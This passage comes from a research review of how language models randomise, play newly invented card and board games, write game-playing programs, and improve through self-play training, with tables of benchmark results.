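This failure seems odd at first, because a program already draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A model could in principle randomise evenly by giving "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of 1/2 each.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o does not randomise as instructed. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of replies. When they asked it to choose A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, it chose A all 200 times. Yet it could state the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

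The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant probably makes models worse at randomising. Jang and colleagues measured the share of a model's choices that would have to change to match the target probabilities. For OLMo 2, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training, this share was 24 percent before assistant training and rose at every later stage, to 44 percent. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5. Yang and Zhang attribute the decline to reinforcement learning that uses questions with a single correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found the same decline in a Mistral model that, according to its public description, was trained as an assistant only on examples.

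Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely words, doesn't fix the problem either, because it pushes choices towards even odds whatever the target odds are. In Foster's game at *k* = 8, it moved Gemma's immediate answers as Column further from the equilibrium of 12.5 percent.

### Patterns in repeated choices

People who try to act randomly tend to keep track of what they have already done. Foster tested whether this helps models by having each one make ten decisions in a row, with the same stated probabilities and its earlier choices visible. At even odds, five of the six models now chose each letter about half the time. But they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected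 from a fair coin.

At a probability of 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. The other models except Qwen3.8 mostly kept choosing the likelier letter. Yang and Zhang found a pattern like Gemma's when they asked for two answers in one reply, where the second answer tended to balance the first. An opponent who remembered the last choice could easily exploit these patterns, even though overall frequencies would not reveal them.

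A better method is to have the model create its own source of randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and use it to make the choice. Models often added up the characters' numeric codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes of "q7Zt" add up to 374, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If Rock is 0, Paper 1 and Scissors 2, the model plays Scissors. The choice depends on every character, so moderate biases in individual characters largely cancel out when the string is long.

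With this method, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the accuracy of a real random-number generator. Misaki and Akiba also tested it in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs written to exploit patterns. The programs could see every earlier move, but the model couldn't. The model's score averaged about zero over matches of 100 games, as an equilibrium player's would, and was worse when the prompt merely told it to choose randomly. But small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the strings contain repeated patterns, which bias the choices.

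### Giving the models a random-number tool

Foster offered the models a simpler solution, a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Foster told them in the prompt that they could decide whether to use the tool, how to use the number, and which action to choose.

In the task with stated probabilities, letting the models request random numbers almost completely solved the problem. The models asked for a number in nearly every decision and usually chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. The average gap between actual and stated frequencies fell from between 16 and 19 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 1 and 3. Even perfect randomisers would have shown gaps of 1.3 to 2.5 points in samples of this size.

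The results in the game were much more mixed. The last two columns show how much extra an informed opponent could earn, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

| | Used the tool as Row, *k* = 8 | Played Top with tool, *k* = 8 | Played Left with tool, *k* = 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
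| Equilibrium | | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 11% | 26% | None detected |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 16% | 24% | None detected |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 0.3% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99% | 9% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 74% | 9% | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 53% | 31% | 56% | 14% |

To estimate these gains, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, used the first half to find the opponent's best action, and used the second to estimate how much that action would earn. With the tool available, the opponent gained about 4 to 14 percent against four of the models. The estimated gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero, but the samples for these two models were small, and the data are consistent with gains of up to 4 percent against Haiku and 9 percent against Luna.

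Some models also have large weaknesses that the averages hide. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of its decisions at *k* = 2, but hardly ever as Row once the big prize grew. At *k* = 8, a Column player who always chose Right against Gemma would earn about a third more than at equilibrium. Gemini and Qwen3.8 also used the tool less as *k* rose. These models seem to randomise only to break ties, so they stop when the payoffs give them a reason to prefer one action.

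Nemotron had a different problem. It used the tool in most decisions, but as Column at *k* = 8 it played Left 31 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5 percent. It probably drew good random numbers but converted them into choices with the wrong probabilities. Given the game's payoffs, a Row player who always chose Top in this setting would earn about two thirds more than at equilibrium, which accounts for most of Nemotron's average of 14 percent. How much such weaknesses reduce a player's payoff in practice depends on the game and the opponent. The next section gives evidence from newly invented card games.

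### Deciding when to randomise

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, made randomising even easier by having the program suggest a random move each round, which the model only had to accept. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins a point. If one player always chooses at random from the remaining horses, each of the other player's horses meets a random opponent whatever order they run in. No plan does better than any other against random play, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose at random.

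Five models from 2025 played one another under three kinds of prompt. One told an old Chinese story about winning a horse race by cleverness, one gave only the rules, and one stated that random choice was the equilibrium. The two weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions under every prompt. The stronger models followed them much more often when the prompt stated the equilibrium, which is better evidence that they can follow advice than that they can work out when to randomise. With the story prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini first guessed that random choice was the equilibrium, but in later rounds it guessed that the best strategy was more complicated.

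The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker opponents and instead exploited those opponents' habits. Yang counts this as abandoning randomisation, but it is sensible because random play in this game only breaks even on average.

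## How well do language models play newly invented games?

A payoff matrix shows what every combination of actions is worth. In most games, players have to work out these values from the rules, often with some cards hidden and more decisions to come. *GENSTRAT* is the largest test of language models in unfamiliar games of this kind. The strongest models it tested broke even against equilibrium play but seldom randomised.

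### Generating a game from a number

Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that assembles two-player betting games from modules, such as dealing, peeking at a card, swapping cards, betting and holding an auction. Each module has its own rule text, so the program produces a rulebook along with the game. An integer seed fixes all the random choices, including the deck, the hand sizes, the betting order and conditions such as "if either player holds a pair". Every game is zero-sum and has hidden cards.

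Random combinations of modules often make poor games, so the program tests each one by playing 2,000 random deals. It rejects a game if, for example, one seat wins more than 65 percent of the deals that have a winner, or if more than a fifth of its phases hardly ever occur. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. From these games, the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible on preliminary measures of difficulty.

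One of the 50, from seed 4643, is the eight-card game mentioned in the first section. Its deck contains the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts, and a deal goes like this:

1. Each player puts 3 of their 10 chips in the pot and gets three private cards. Certain hands, such as three clubs, entitle their holder to peek at one of the opponent's cards.
2. In the first betting round, players may bet any amount they have left.
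3. If both players are still in and have more than 3 chips, each may peek at an opposing card, at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip. Both then draw a card, and the player with more chips gets a free peek.
4. In the second betting round, each bet is 1 chip.
5. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and the combination determines who pays whom. If the first player holds a king, each player may then swap a random card with the other.
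6. The higher hand wins the pot. A hand scores the total of its ranks, with 11 for a jack, 12 for a queen and 13 for a king. A pair of jacks adds 3 points, and each king subtracts 3.

Habits from poker would mislead a player here. The penalty makes a king worth 10, no more than a ten, and two jacks (25) beat two queens (24). The peek in step 3 is worthless because the two draws use up the deck, so by the second betting round each player can deduce that the opponent holds all the other cards. A model can discover this only by thinking through the rules of this game.

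### Five measures of difficulty

The researchers measured each game in five ways, using simulated play by simple programs instead of the language models' results:

- *State space* is the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
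- *Information* is how much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards when it simulates the rest of the deal.
- *Precision* is the cost of choosing an action close to the best one, such as a slightly different bet.

Temporal contingency mattered most. To calculate it, the researchers try each available action in many possible futures and split the variance of the results into three parts. The first comes from some actions being better on average, the second from some futures being better whatever the player does, and the third from the best action changing with the future. Temporal contingency is the third part's share of the total.

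Suppose betting earns 4 chips in one future and loses 2 in another, while checking earns 1 in both. The four results have a variance of 4.5. Both actions average 1, so the choice of action alone contributes nothing to the variance. The average result is 2.5 in the good future and −0.5 in the bad one, which contributes 2.25. The remaining 2.25 arises because betting is better in one future and checking is better in the other. This is half the total variance, so the score is 0.5. But a high score doesn't always mean that a game rewards planning, since guessing a hidden coin toss would score 1, the maximum.

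### The tournament

Nine models played one another in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Altogether they played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither model gained from better cards. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about which model they faced.

The table gives each model's strength in chips per deal. The difference between two models' strengths is the expected chip margin, which is one model's gain minus the other's. If one model wins 3 chips from the other, the margin is 6. Asterisks mark the September models.

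| Model | Strength, all 50 games | 95% interval | Strength, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | +1.10 |
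| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The broad ranking is reliable. When the researchers removed any one game and recalculated, models changed places only with others of similar strength. But the order at the top is uncertain, partly because each September model met only three to five opponents.

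The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips in all 50 games to 5.6 in the eight hardest. Without Llama, an outlier, the gap still roughly doubles, from 1.3 to 2.7. The choice of "hardest" games is partly circular, because the researchers weighted the five measures by how strongly each separated the models. But the gap is still 5.2 chips in the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that doesn't use the models' results. Larger stakes explain some of the growth. When the researchers adjusted for how much payoffs vary under random play, the gap was 1.35 times as large in the hardest games as overall, down from 1.7 times.

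Weaker and stronger models make different mistakes. The three weakest lose mostly because they misjudge their own cards, and their most damaging error is calling a bet with a weak hand. The strongest models rarely make this error, and differ from one another mainly in hard games with high temporal contingency.

Later checks showed that 34 of the 50 games' rulebooks omitted or misstated a detail, such as whether an auction prize involved a random card. Both players read the same text, and removing the affected games left the broad ranking unchanged. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, with nine models, Shadarevian and colleagues wrote that the GPT and Claude models' advantage varied more unpredictably between similar games than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The latest version can't distinguish these models on that measure.

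### Breaking even against equilibrium play

To measure how close models come to perfect play, which a tournament ranking doesn't show, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models played a total of 1,080 matches against these strategies, playing each deal from both seats.

The five strongest models in this test lost 0.004 chips per deal on average, which is effectively zero, though the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. No model could win in the long run, because an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the value of the game, which averages zero when players swap seats.

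The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1 percent of its decisions. For the strongest group of models, the share fell from 98 percent in the easiest third of games to 93 percent in the hardest, and for the weakest group from 89 to 69 percent. The researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because most of the others are too large to solve on one machine. The models may fall far short of equilibrium play in the games that separate them most.

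These results show that the best models usually avoid bad moves in games they have never seen, but not that the models are hard to exploit. By the indifference principle, a model can have zero regret even if it always plays just one of the actions that the equilibrium mixes, as Row could in the first section's worked game.

For example, one three-card game from the benchmark (seed 4968) uses a jack, a queen and a king, and its rules reveal who holds the queen. When that player faces a bet, the bettor must hold the jack or the king. At equilibrium, a player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability 9/13. If the two cards are equally likely, 9 in every 22 bets are bluffs, which makes calling and folding equally good for the queen's holder. Players who always fold the queen or always call with it therefore have no regret against this strategy. But a player who always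 folds would lose to an opponent who bluffs with every jack, and a player who always calls would lose to one who never bluffs.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this equilibrium in their written reasoning. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can work out an unfamiliar game's equilibrium from its rules. But deriving the equilibrium didn't always win more chips. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right in practice because the bettors almost always held the king. Astra bluffed against Llama, which called with the queen every time, and lost six chips per bluff. Astra still came out ahead in this game on average, but its estimated strength was −0.95, well below the average model's. It did too little to exploit a weak opponent that always called.

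### What an opponent could gain from predictable play

The researchers tested whether models randomise by giving each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy is to mix actions. The strongest models nearly always chose the action with the higher equilibrium probability. Astra varied its answer in only 9 percent of these situations. GPT-5.4's choices came closest to the equilibrium probabilities. The weaker models more often settled on the action with the lower probability.

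The researchers then calculated that a best-responding opponent could use these habits to gain about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 against the top group on average and 0.13 against the weakest group. These amounts are small, but the calculation assumes that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so it leaves out the model's other mistakes and any way of combining them. It also covers only solved games. The researchers didn't train an opponent specifically to beat a model, the method that exposed KataGo's weaknesses.

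Predictable play did much more harm in the matching-pennies games of the previous section. Hidden cards probably explain part of the difference. A player who always bets with a king and always checks with a queen is predictable only to someone who can see the cards. Shuffling the cards provides some of the randomness that a matching-pennies player has to produce without help.

### Knowing the opponent's strategy

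Another test measured whether models could exploit an opponent's known strategy. Three language models wrote programs that encoded complete strategies for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, sometimes with the full strategy added to the rulebook and sometimes without.

Seeing the strategy increased the models' results by an average of 0.72 chips per deal. In five solved games, the researchers could compare each model's play with the best and worst possible responses to the program. In the table, 0 is the worst response and 1 is the best, so values slightly above 1 reflect chance.

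| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models could therefore find a near-best response in an unfamiliar game once they knew what the opponent would do, but Llama couldn't, even with the opponent's strategy written out in its prompt.

Without that help, reasoning about the opponent doesn't seem to have increased winnings in the tournament. The researchers had another language model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Higher winnings were correlated with reasoning about one's own cards in games where those cards mattered most, and with planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such correlation. These correlations may not be causal, since a player may simply reason more about its hand when the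 hand is decisive. In a more direct test, four models won more chips when they had a larger budget for reasoning, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that result came from only three games.

The tournament format probably explains why reasoning about opponents didn't help. Models could learn very little about an opponent from a single deal, and they couldn't carry anything over to the next one. Measured opponent dependence was also very low. When simple, mostly random strategies played one another, the particular pairing accounted for a median of 0.06 percent of the variation in outcomes. But the gain from disclosure shows that understanding a more deliberate opponent can help. Matches over many deals would test whether models can learn an opponent's habits, and games with more players would test whether they can track several opponents at once.

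### Fresh games and other kinds of game

A model could do well in all 50 games because it has read a lot about poker. To check this, the researchers tested ten models on three further sets of games, each less like the original benchmark than the last:

1. For ten fresh betting games, they predicted each model's strength before any match took place. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.
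2. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.
3. They also built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games, and reached 0.95 for the six combined.

The market and the negotiation are general-sum games. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more of each deal for themselves. The five weaker models made all but one of the deals that left a player worse off than if it had walked away.

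The ranking seems to measure more than general ability. Scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, had a correlation of 0.72 with strength in the six new games. The original ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with that strength after adjusting for LMArena scores, although with only ten models the 95 percent interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

This is good evidence that some strategic skill carries over between games, and that it isn't only skill at poker. But the correlations reflect only the models' ranking, which could stay the same even in a game that all ten play badly. The researchers had no equilibrium to compare the models' play with in these six games.

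In all these tests, the models also received the complete rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 new games in which players normally have to discover the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games without the rules and 69 with them. A model that plays a game well when given the rules may therefore do much worse if it has to learn them through play.

### Games written by a language model

An earlier benchmark had less encouraging results. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent on each game by self-play, saving copies during training. They then picked the pair of copies with the most one-sided results and used the loser as the language models' opponent. To ensure that every opponent was clearly beatable, they kept only games in which the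 winner of that pair won more than 80 percent of the time. After this and other checks, 126 games remained.

Each language model played 30 matches of every game. The four models without a reasoning mode won 7 to 10 percent of their matches. Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini won 31 percent, DeepSeek R1 33 percent and o1 36 percent. Although o1 had written the games, its lead over the other two reasoning models is within the margin of error.

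One of these games, called Isolation, has a simple solution. Players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one that is already taken. A player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's every move. The board is symmetric before each of the opponent's moves, so the mirrored square is always available. A program can also find good moves by searching possible continuations, without using the symmetry.

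Verma and colleagues found that the models often failed to plan several turns ahead. In a racing game with captures, o1 advanced a piece to where its opponent could capture it, then recaptured but left its own side undefended. Another of its pieces never moved from the starting square.

The two benchmarks' results aren't directly comparable. This one reports win rates against a single opponent per game, which may play badly, not distance from equilibrium. Its models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The gap between models with and without reasoning is still informative because all of them played the same games against the same opponents.

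### Judging a game before playing it

Good players can often tell from a game's rules who has the advantage. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people do this, using 121 variations on tic-tac-toe. The variations differed in board size, winning conditions and number of moves per turn, and in some, completing a line meant losing. The 238 participants read the rules, saw an empty board and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player.

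A simple model of human thinking predicted people's average answers about as well as the noise in the data allowed. It simulates the game about six times. At each turn it looks only one move ahead and chooses partly at random, favoring moves that build its own line or block the opponent's. A program that searched about five moves deep predicted people's answers less well.

A companion study, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave language models the same task. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the correct result under optimal play, which was always a win, draw or loss for the first player. The second column of the table shows how much of the variation in correct results each set of judgements accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The third shows how often a judgement was close to the correct result.

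| Source of the judgement | Variation explained (R²) | Close to correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69% |
| Simulated random play | 0.39 | 57% |
| Simulated play, one move ahead | 0.69 | 75% |
| Deep search program | 0.89 | 91% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 0.31 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3, immediate answer | 0.35 | 61% |
| o1 | 0.50 | 72% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% |

By the first measure, models that answered immediately did worse than simulated random play. GPT-5 did better than people but not as well as a deep search. DeepSeek R1's written reasoning shows that it sometimes played through imaginary games but more often relied on analogies with known games or other arguments.

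GPT-5's judgements were closer to optimal play than o3's were, but further from people's judgements. This matters when playing against inexperienced humans, because optimal play can be a poor predictor of what they will do. Collins and colleagues also found it hard to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice.

### Writing a program that plays the game

A language model can write code that plays the game instead of choosing every move itself. The code can check far more possibilities than the model could write out. Even simple search can play well. In the one new strategy game in *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), some small language models lost to an opponent that moved at random, while a search program won 89 to 95 percent of its games against three programs of intermediate strength.

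Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a game's rules and records of five random matches, then wrote a simulator of the game. Automatic tests compared the simulator with the records, and the model fixed any errors. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method, then chose the moves. It plays out many possible continuations in the simulator, tries moves more often if they have done well so far, and picks the most promising one.

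The researchers tested this on ten games, including four that they had invented. In nine of the ten, the resulting player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. In the games without hidden information, it also did about as well as the same search with a perfect simulator, so the model had translated the rules accurately. Gin rummy was much harder, and after 500 attempts at corrections the simulator still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong. The player using that simulator still beat Gemini playing directly, mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a legal move. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a familiar game, Connect Four, where simulator and search beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

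In these systems, the language model mainly translates the rules, and the search chooses the moves. Li and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, improve the search as well. It repeatedly edited the search code shared by all games and the code that gives advice for each game, such as which moves look promising. Using 50 training games, the system tested each edit in matches and built further edits on the versions that did best.

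The researchers then compared the resulting search methods with 15 established ones, giving every method the same game-specific advice. The new methods ranked above a standard method from AlphaZero in 62 percent of 19 held-out games and 70 percent of 360 generated ones, so they had not simply adapted to the quirks of the training games. But when both used neural networks trained on each game, the new methods and AlphaZero's performed about equally well.

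Knowledge of the game still matters a great deal. Against specialised programs at their easiest settings, the new search players scored 32 to 41 percent in Othello, at most 10 percent in Go on a small board, and at most 7 percent in chess. At harder settings, the specialised programs won nearly every game.

Hidden information causes a further problem, because a program that searches has to estimate what the opponent holds. The program from Li and colleagues learned to base these estimates on the opponent's actions. This raised its exploitability, measured as the average of the players' regrets, from 0.91 to 1.21 chips per hand in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. An opponent who knows how the program interprets actions can choose actions that mislead it. Even the lower figures are far from zero, so these programs don't play close to equilibrium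 in games with hidden information.

Models also do poorly at writing a complete player when they can't start from clear rules and a search method. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), thirteen models that accept images wrote programs to play 16 simple games and averaged an overall score of only 0.155. Their main difficulty was turning partial information about the screen into a good sequence of actions, rather than recognising what was on it.

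## Does practice on some games improve language models' play in others?

The models in the previous section played new games using only the skill they had gained from general training. Several research groups have tried to improve that skill by having a model practise a few simple games against itself. The trained models do much better in unseen games than before, but much of the improvement may come from learning to take part in a game properly rather than from learning strategy.

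### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which players trade goods. The current model always plays both seats, whereas PSRO trains against a mixture of earlier strategies. The winning seat gets a reward of 1 and the losing seat gets −1, while a draw gives both 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the winning seat's text more likely and the losing seat's text less likely.

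Kuhn poker shows what this kind of reward measures. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Both players put one chip in the pot and get one card, and either may bet one more chip. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, set the reward equal to the chips won or lost in a hand, which might go like this:

1. The first player has the jack. The model reasons that a bet may scare off a queen, and bets.
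2. The second player has the queen. The model reasons that the bet probably means a king, and folds.
3. The first player wins one chip and the second player loses one.

The training algorithm now makes the bluff and the reasoning behind it more likely, and the fold less likely. But the fold wasn't a mistake, because at equilibrium one in four of the bets that a queen faces is a bluff, so calling loses an average of 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 chip, the same as folding. If the second player had called, the bluff would have lost two chips, and training would have made it less likely. Rewards therefore show how good a play is only when averaged over many hands.

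Games that favor one seat add more noise. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player was winning 62 percent of games and the second 38 percent, so their average rewards were about 0.25 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the rewards, or baseline, for each seat of each game and subtract it from the result. A win from the first seat then counts as 0.75 and a win from the second as 1.25. A single baseline for both seats would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so it would not correct for the first player's advantage. When the researchers removed the separate baselines, the model soon stopped reasoning and replied with only an action, such as "bet".

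Nie and colleagues proved that scoring one answer for both players cancels out all learning. That problem doesn't arise here, because each seat's reward applies only to what the model wrote in that seat.

### Larger relatives of the training games

Playing a bigger version of a training game is a mild test of transfer. Liu and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no assistant training. They also trained a copy of it to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

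| | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training games | 18% | 39% | 47% |
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board | 6% | 18% | 27% |
| Kuhn poker with five cards | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Negotiation over eight resources | 6% | 9% | 31% |

Imitation should also teach a model the rules and the answer format, so the gap between the last two columns suggests that self-play taught something more. But the win rates don't show how many losses came from illegal moves, and a model that has only imitated games on a small board may make more illegal moves on a large one.

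Yuan and colleagues used test games that differed a little more from the training games. They trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. They tested on Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger Hanabi. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B, could already reason at length.

Their opponents were also better suited to measuring strategy. In Leduc poker, the model played against a close approximation of the equilibrium strategy. In Connect Four, it played against two search programs, one limited to 10 continuations per move and the other to 100. In Hanabi, it played with a copy of itself. The scores below are averaged over both seats and range from 0 (the worst performance observed) to 100 (the best possible).

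| Training games | Connect Four | Leduc poker | Larger Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe only | 23 | 43 | 30 |
| Kuhn poker only | 20 | 63 | 29 |
| Small Hanabi only | 16 | 46 | 34 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | 18 | 30 | 11 |
| All three | 20 | 55 | 37 |
| All three, with SPIRAL's baselines | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Among the models trained on a single game, the one that practised the most similar game scores best in each column, as expected if some of the learning were specific to a kind of game. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on all three games raised the Leduc score from 7 to 54, the Hanabi score from 5 to 37 and the Connect Four score from 10 to 22.

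Other results are hard to explain as learned strategy. The model trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker did worse at Leduc than models trained on either game alone, and adding a cooperative game to its training nearly doubled its Leduc score. Skill at Kuhn poker also didn't guarantee skill at Leduc. The model with SPIRAL's baselines was about as good at Kuhn poker as the model in the row above it (42 against 40), but it scored only 6 at Leduc. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to their own method, which credits each turn with the rewards that follow it.

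The researchers also trained a model on Kuhn poker against a fixed equilibrium opponent instead of against itself. It played Kuhn poker fairly well but scored 0 in all five other games, including tic-tac-toe. They call this strategic collapse, but a score of 0 in tic-tac-toe looks more like an inability to produce legal moves.

A score of 55 against near-equilibrium play in Leduc also means high regret. As earlier sections explained, even a player with no regret against an equilibrium opponent may be easy to exploit.

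### Games of another kind

Liu and colleagues also used three games that are less like the training games. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling for points but loses the turn's total if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other. The opponent was again Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
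|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 8% | 0% | 50% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 25% | 98% | 76% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | 80% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 28% | 99% | 82% |
| Self-play on negotiation | 26% | 99% | 83% |
| Self-play on all three | 32% | 100% | 84% |

Averaged over these games, self-play on all three training games raised the base model's win rate from 19 to 72 percent. But the instruction-tuned model, which had learned to follow requests without this game training, reached 66 percent, only about 6 points less. It differs from the base model in many ways, so it isn't a perfect control, but its result shows that a model can do nearly as well without self-play.

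The researchers argue that each training game develops a different skill, such as spatial reasoning from tic-tac-toe. However, which game a model had practised made little difference to its results against Gemini. The three specialists differed more when they played one another. In Pig Dice, the poker specialist won 92 percent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1 percent. Yet the negotiation specialist had beaten Gemini 99 percent of the time. Gemini must therefore have played this game extremely badly, and a model could beat it consistently while playing very poorly itself.

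Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to encourage reasoning that carries over to other tasks. They kept SPIRAL's three games and had GPT-4 score the model's written reasoning. If *A* is the game result minus the baseline, the new training signal is

*Aφ* + 0.2*ψ*,

where *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well it develops over the game. The first term doesn't simply favour abstract reasoning. After a win, abstract reasoning gets full credit, but after a loss it gets full blame, while reasoning tied to the particular game gets little of either.

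Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, STRATAGEM's model had win rates of 0.35 in Snake, 0.96 in Pig Dice and 0.80 in Truth and Deception. A SPIRAL model that the researchers retrained had win rates of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.72. Each model played only 10 matches per game, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The original SPIRAL model's win rates were about as high as STRATAGEM's, which suggests that the retrained SPIRAL model was a weak baseline.

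### Hundreds of new games to practise on

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, tested whether more training games would help. They generated new zero-sum games in five steps:

1. GPT-5 writes rules that fit one of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards or trading resources. Each template is a generalised version of one of SPIRAL's games.
2. GPT-5 then writes only the code specific to that game. For a card game, this is mainly a function that ranks hands. Fixed code handles dealing, betting, hidden cards and rewards.
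3. Automatic tests replay the game from fixed random seeds. They check, for example, that rewards add up to zero and that hidden cards stay hidden.
4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own version from the same rules. If the two versions produce different results, the game is out.
5. A program creates variants by changing the symbols, the rules or the size, and tests those too.

The fourth step catches errors that the others miss. When the researchers deliberately swapped the winner and loser in a game's code, all the other tests still passed.

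The collection has 26 new games, selected from 80 proposals. In one card game, the hand closest to a target total without exceeding it wins. In one grid game, a player who completes a square of a single colour loses. Including SPIRAL's three games, there are 29 families and 336 variants. The games vary less than those in *GENSTRAT*, where the sequence of phases also changes. Every card game here has the same betting structure, and mainly the ranking of hands is new.

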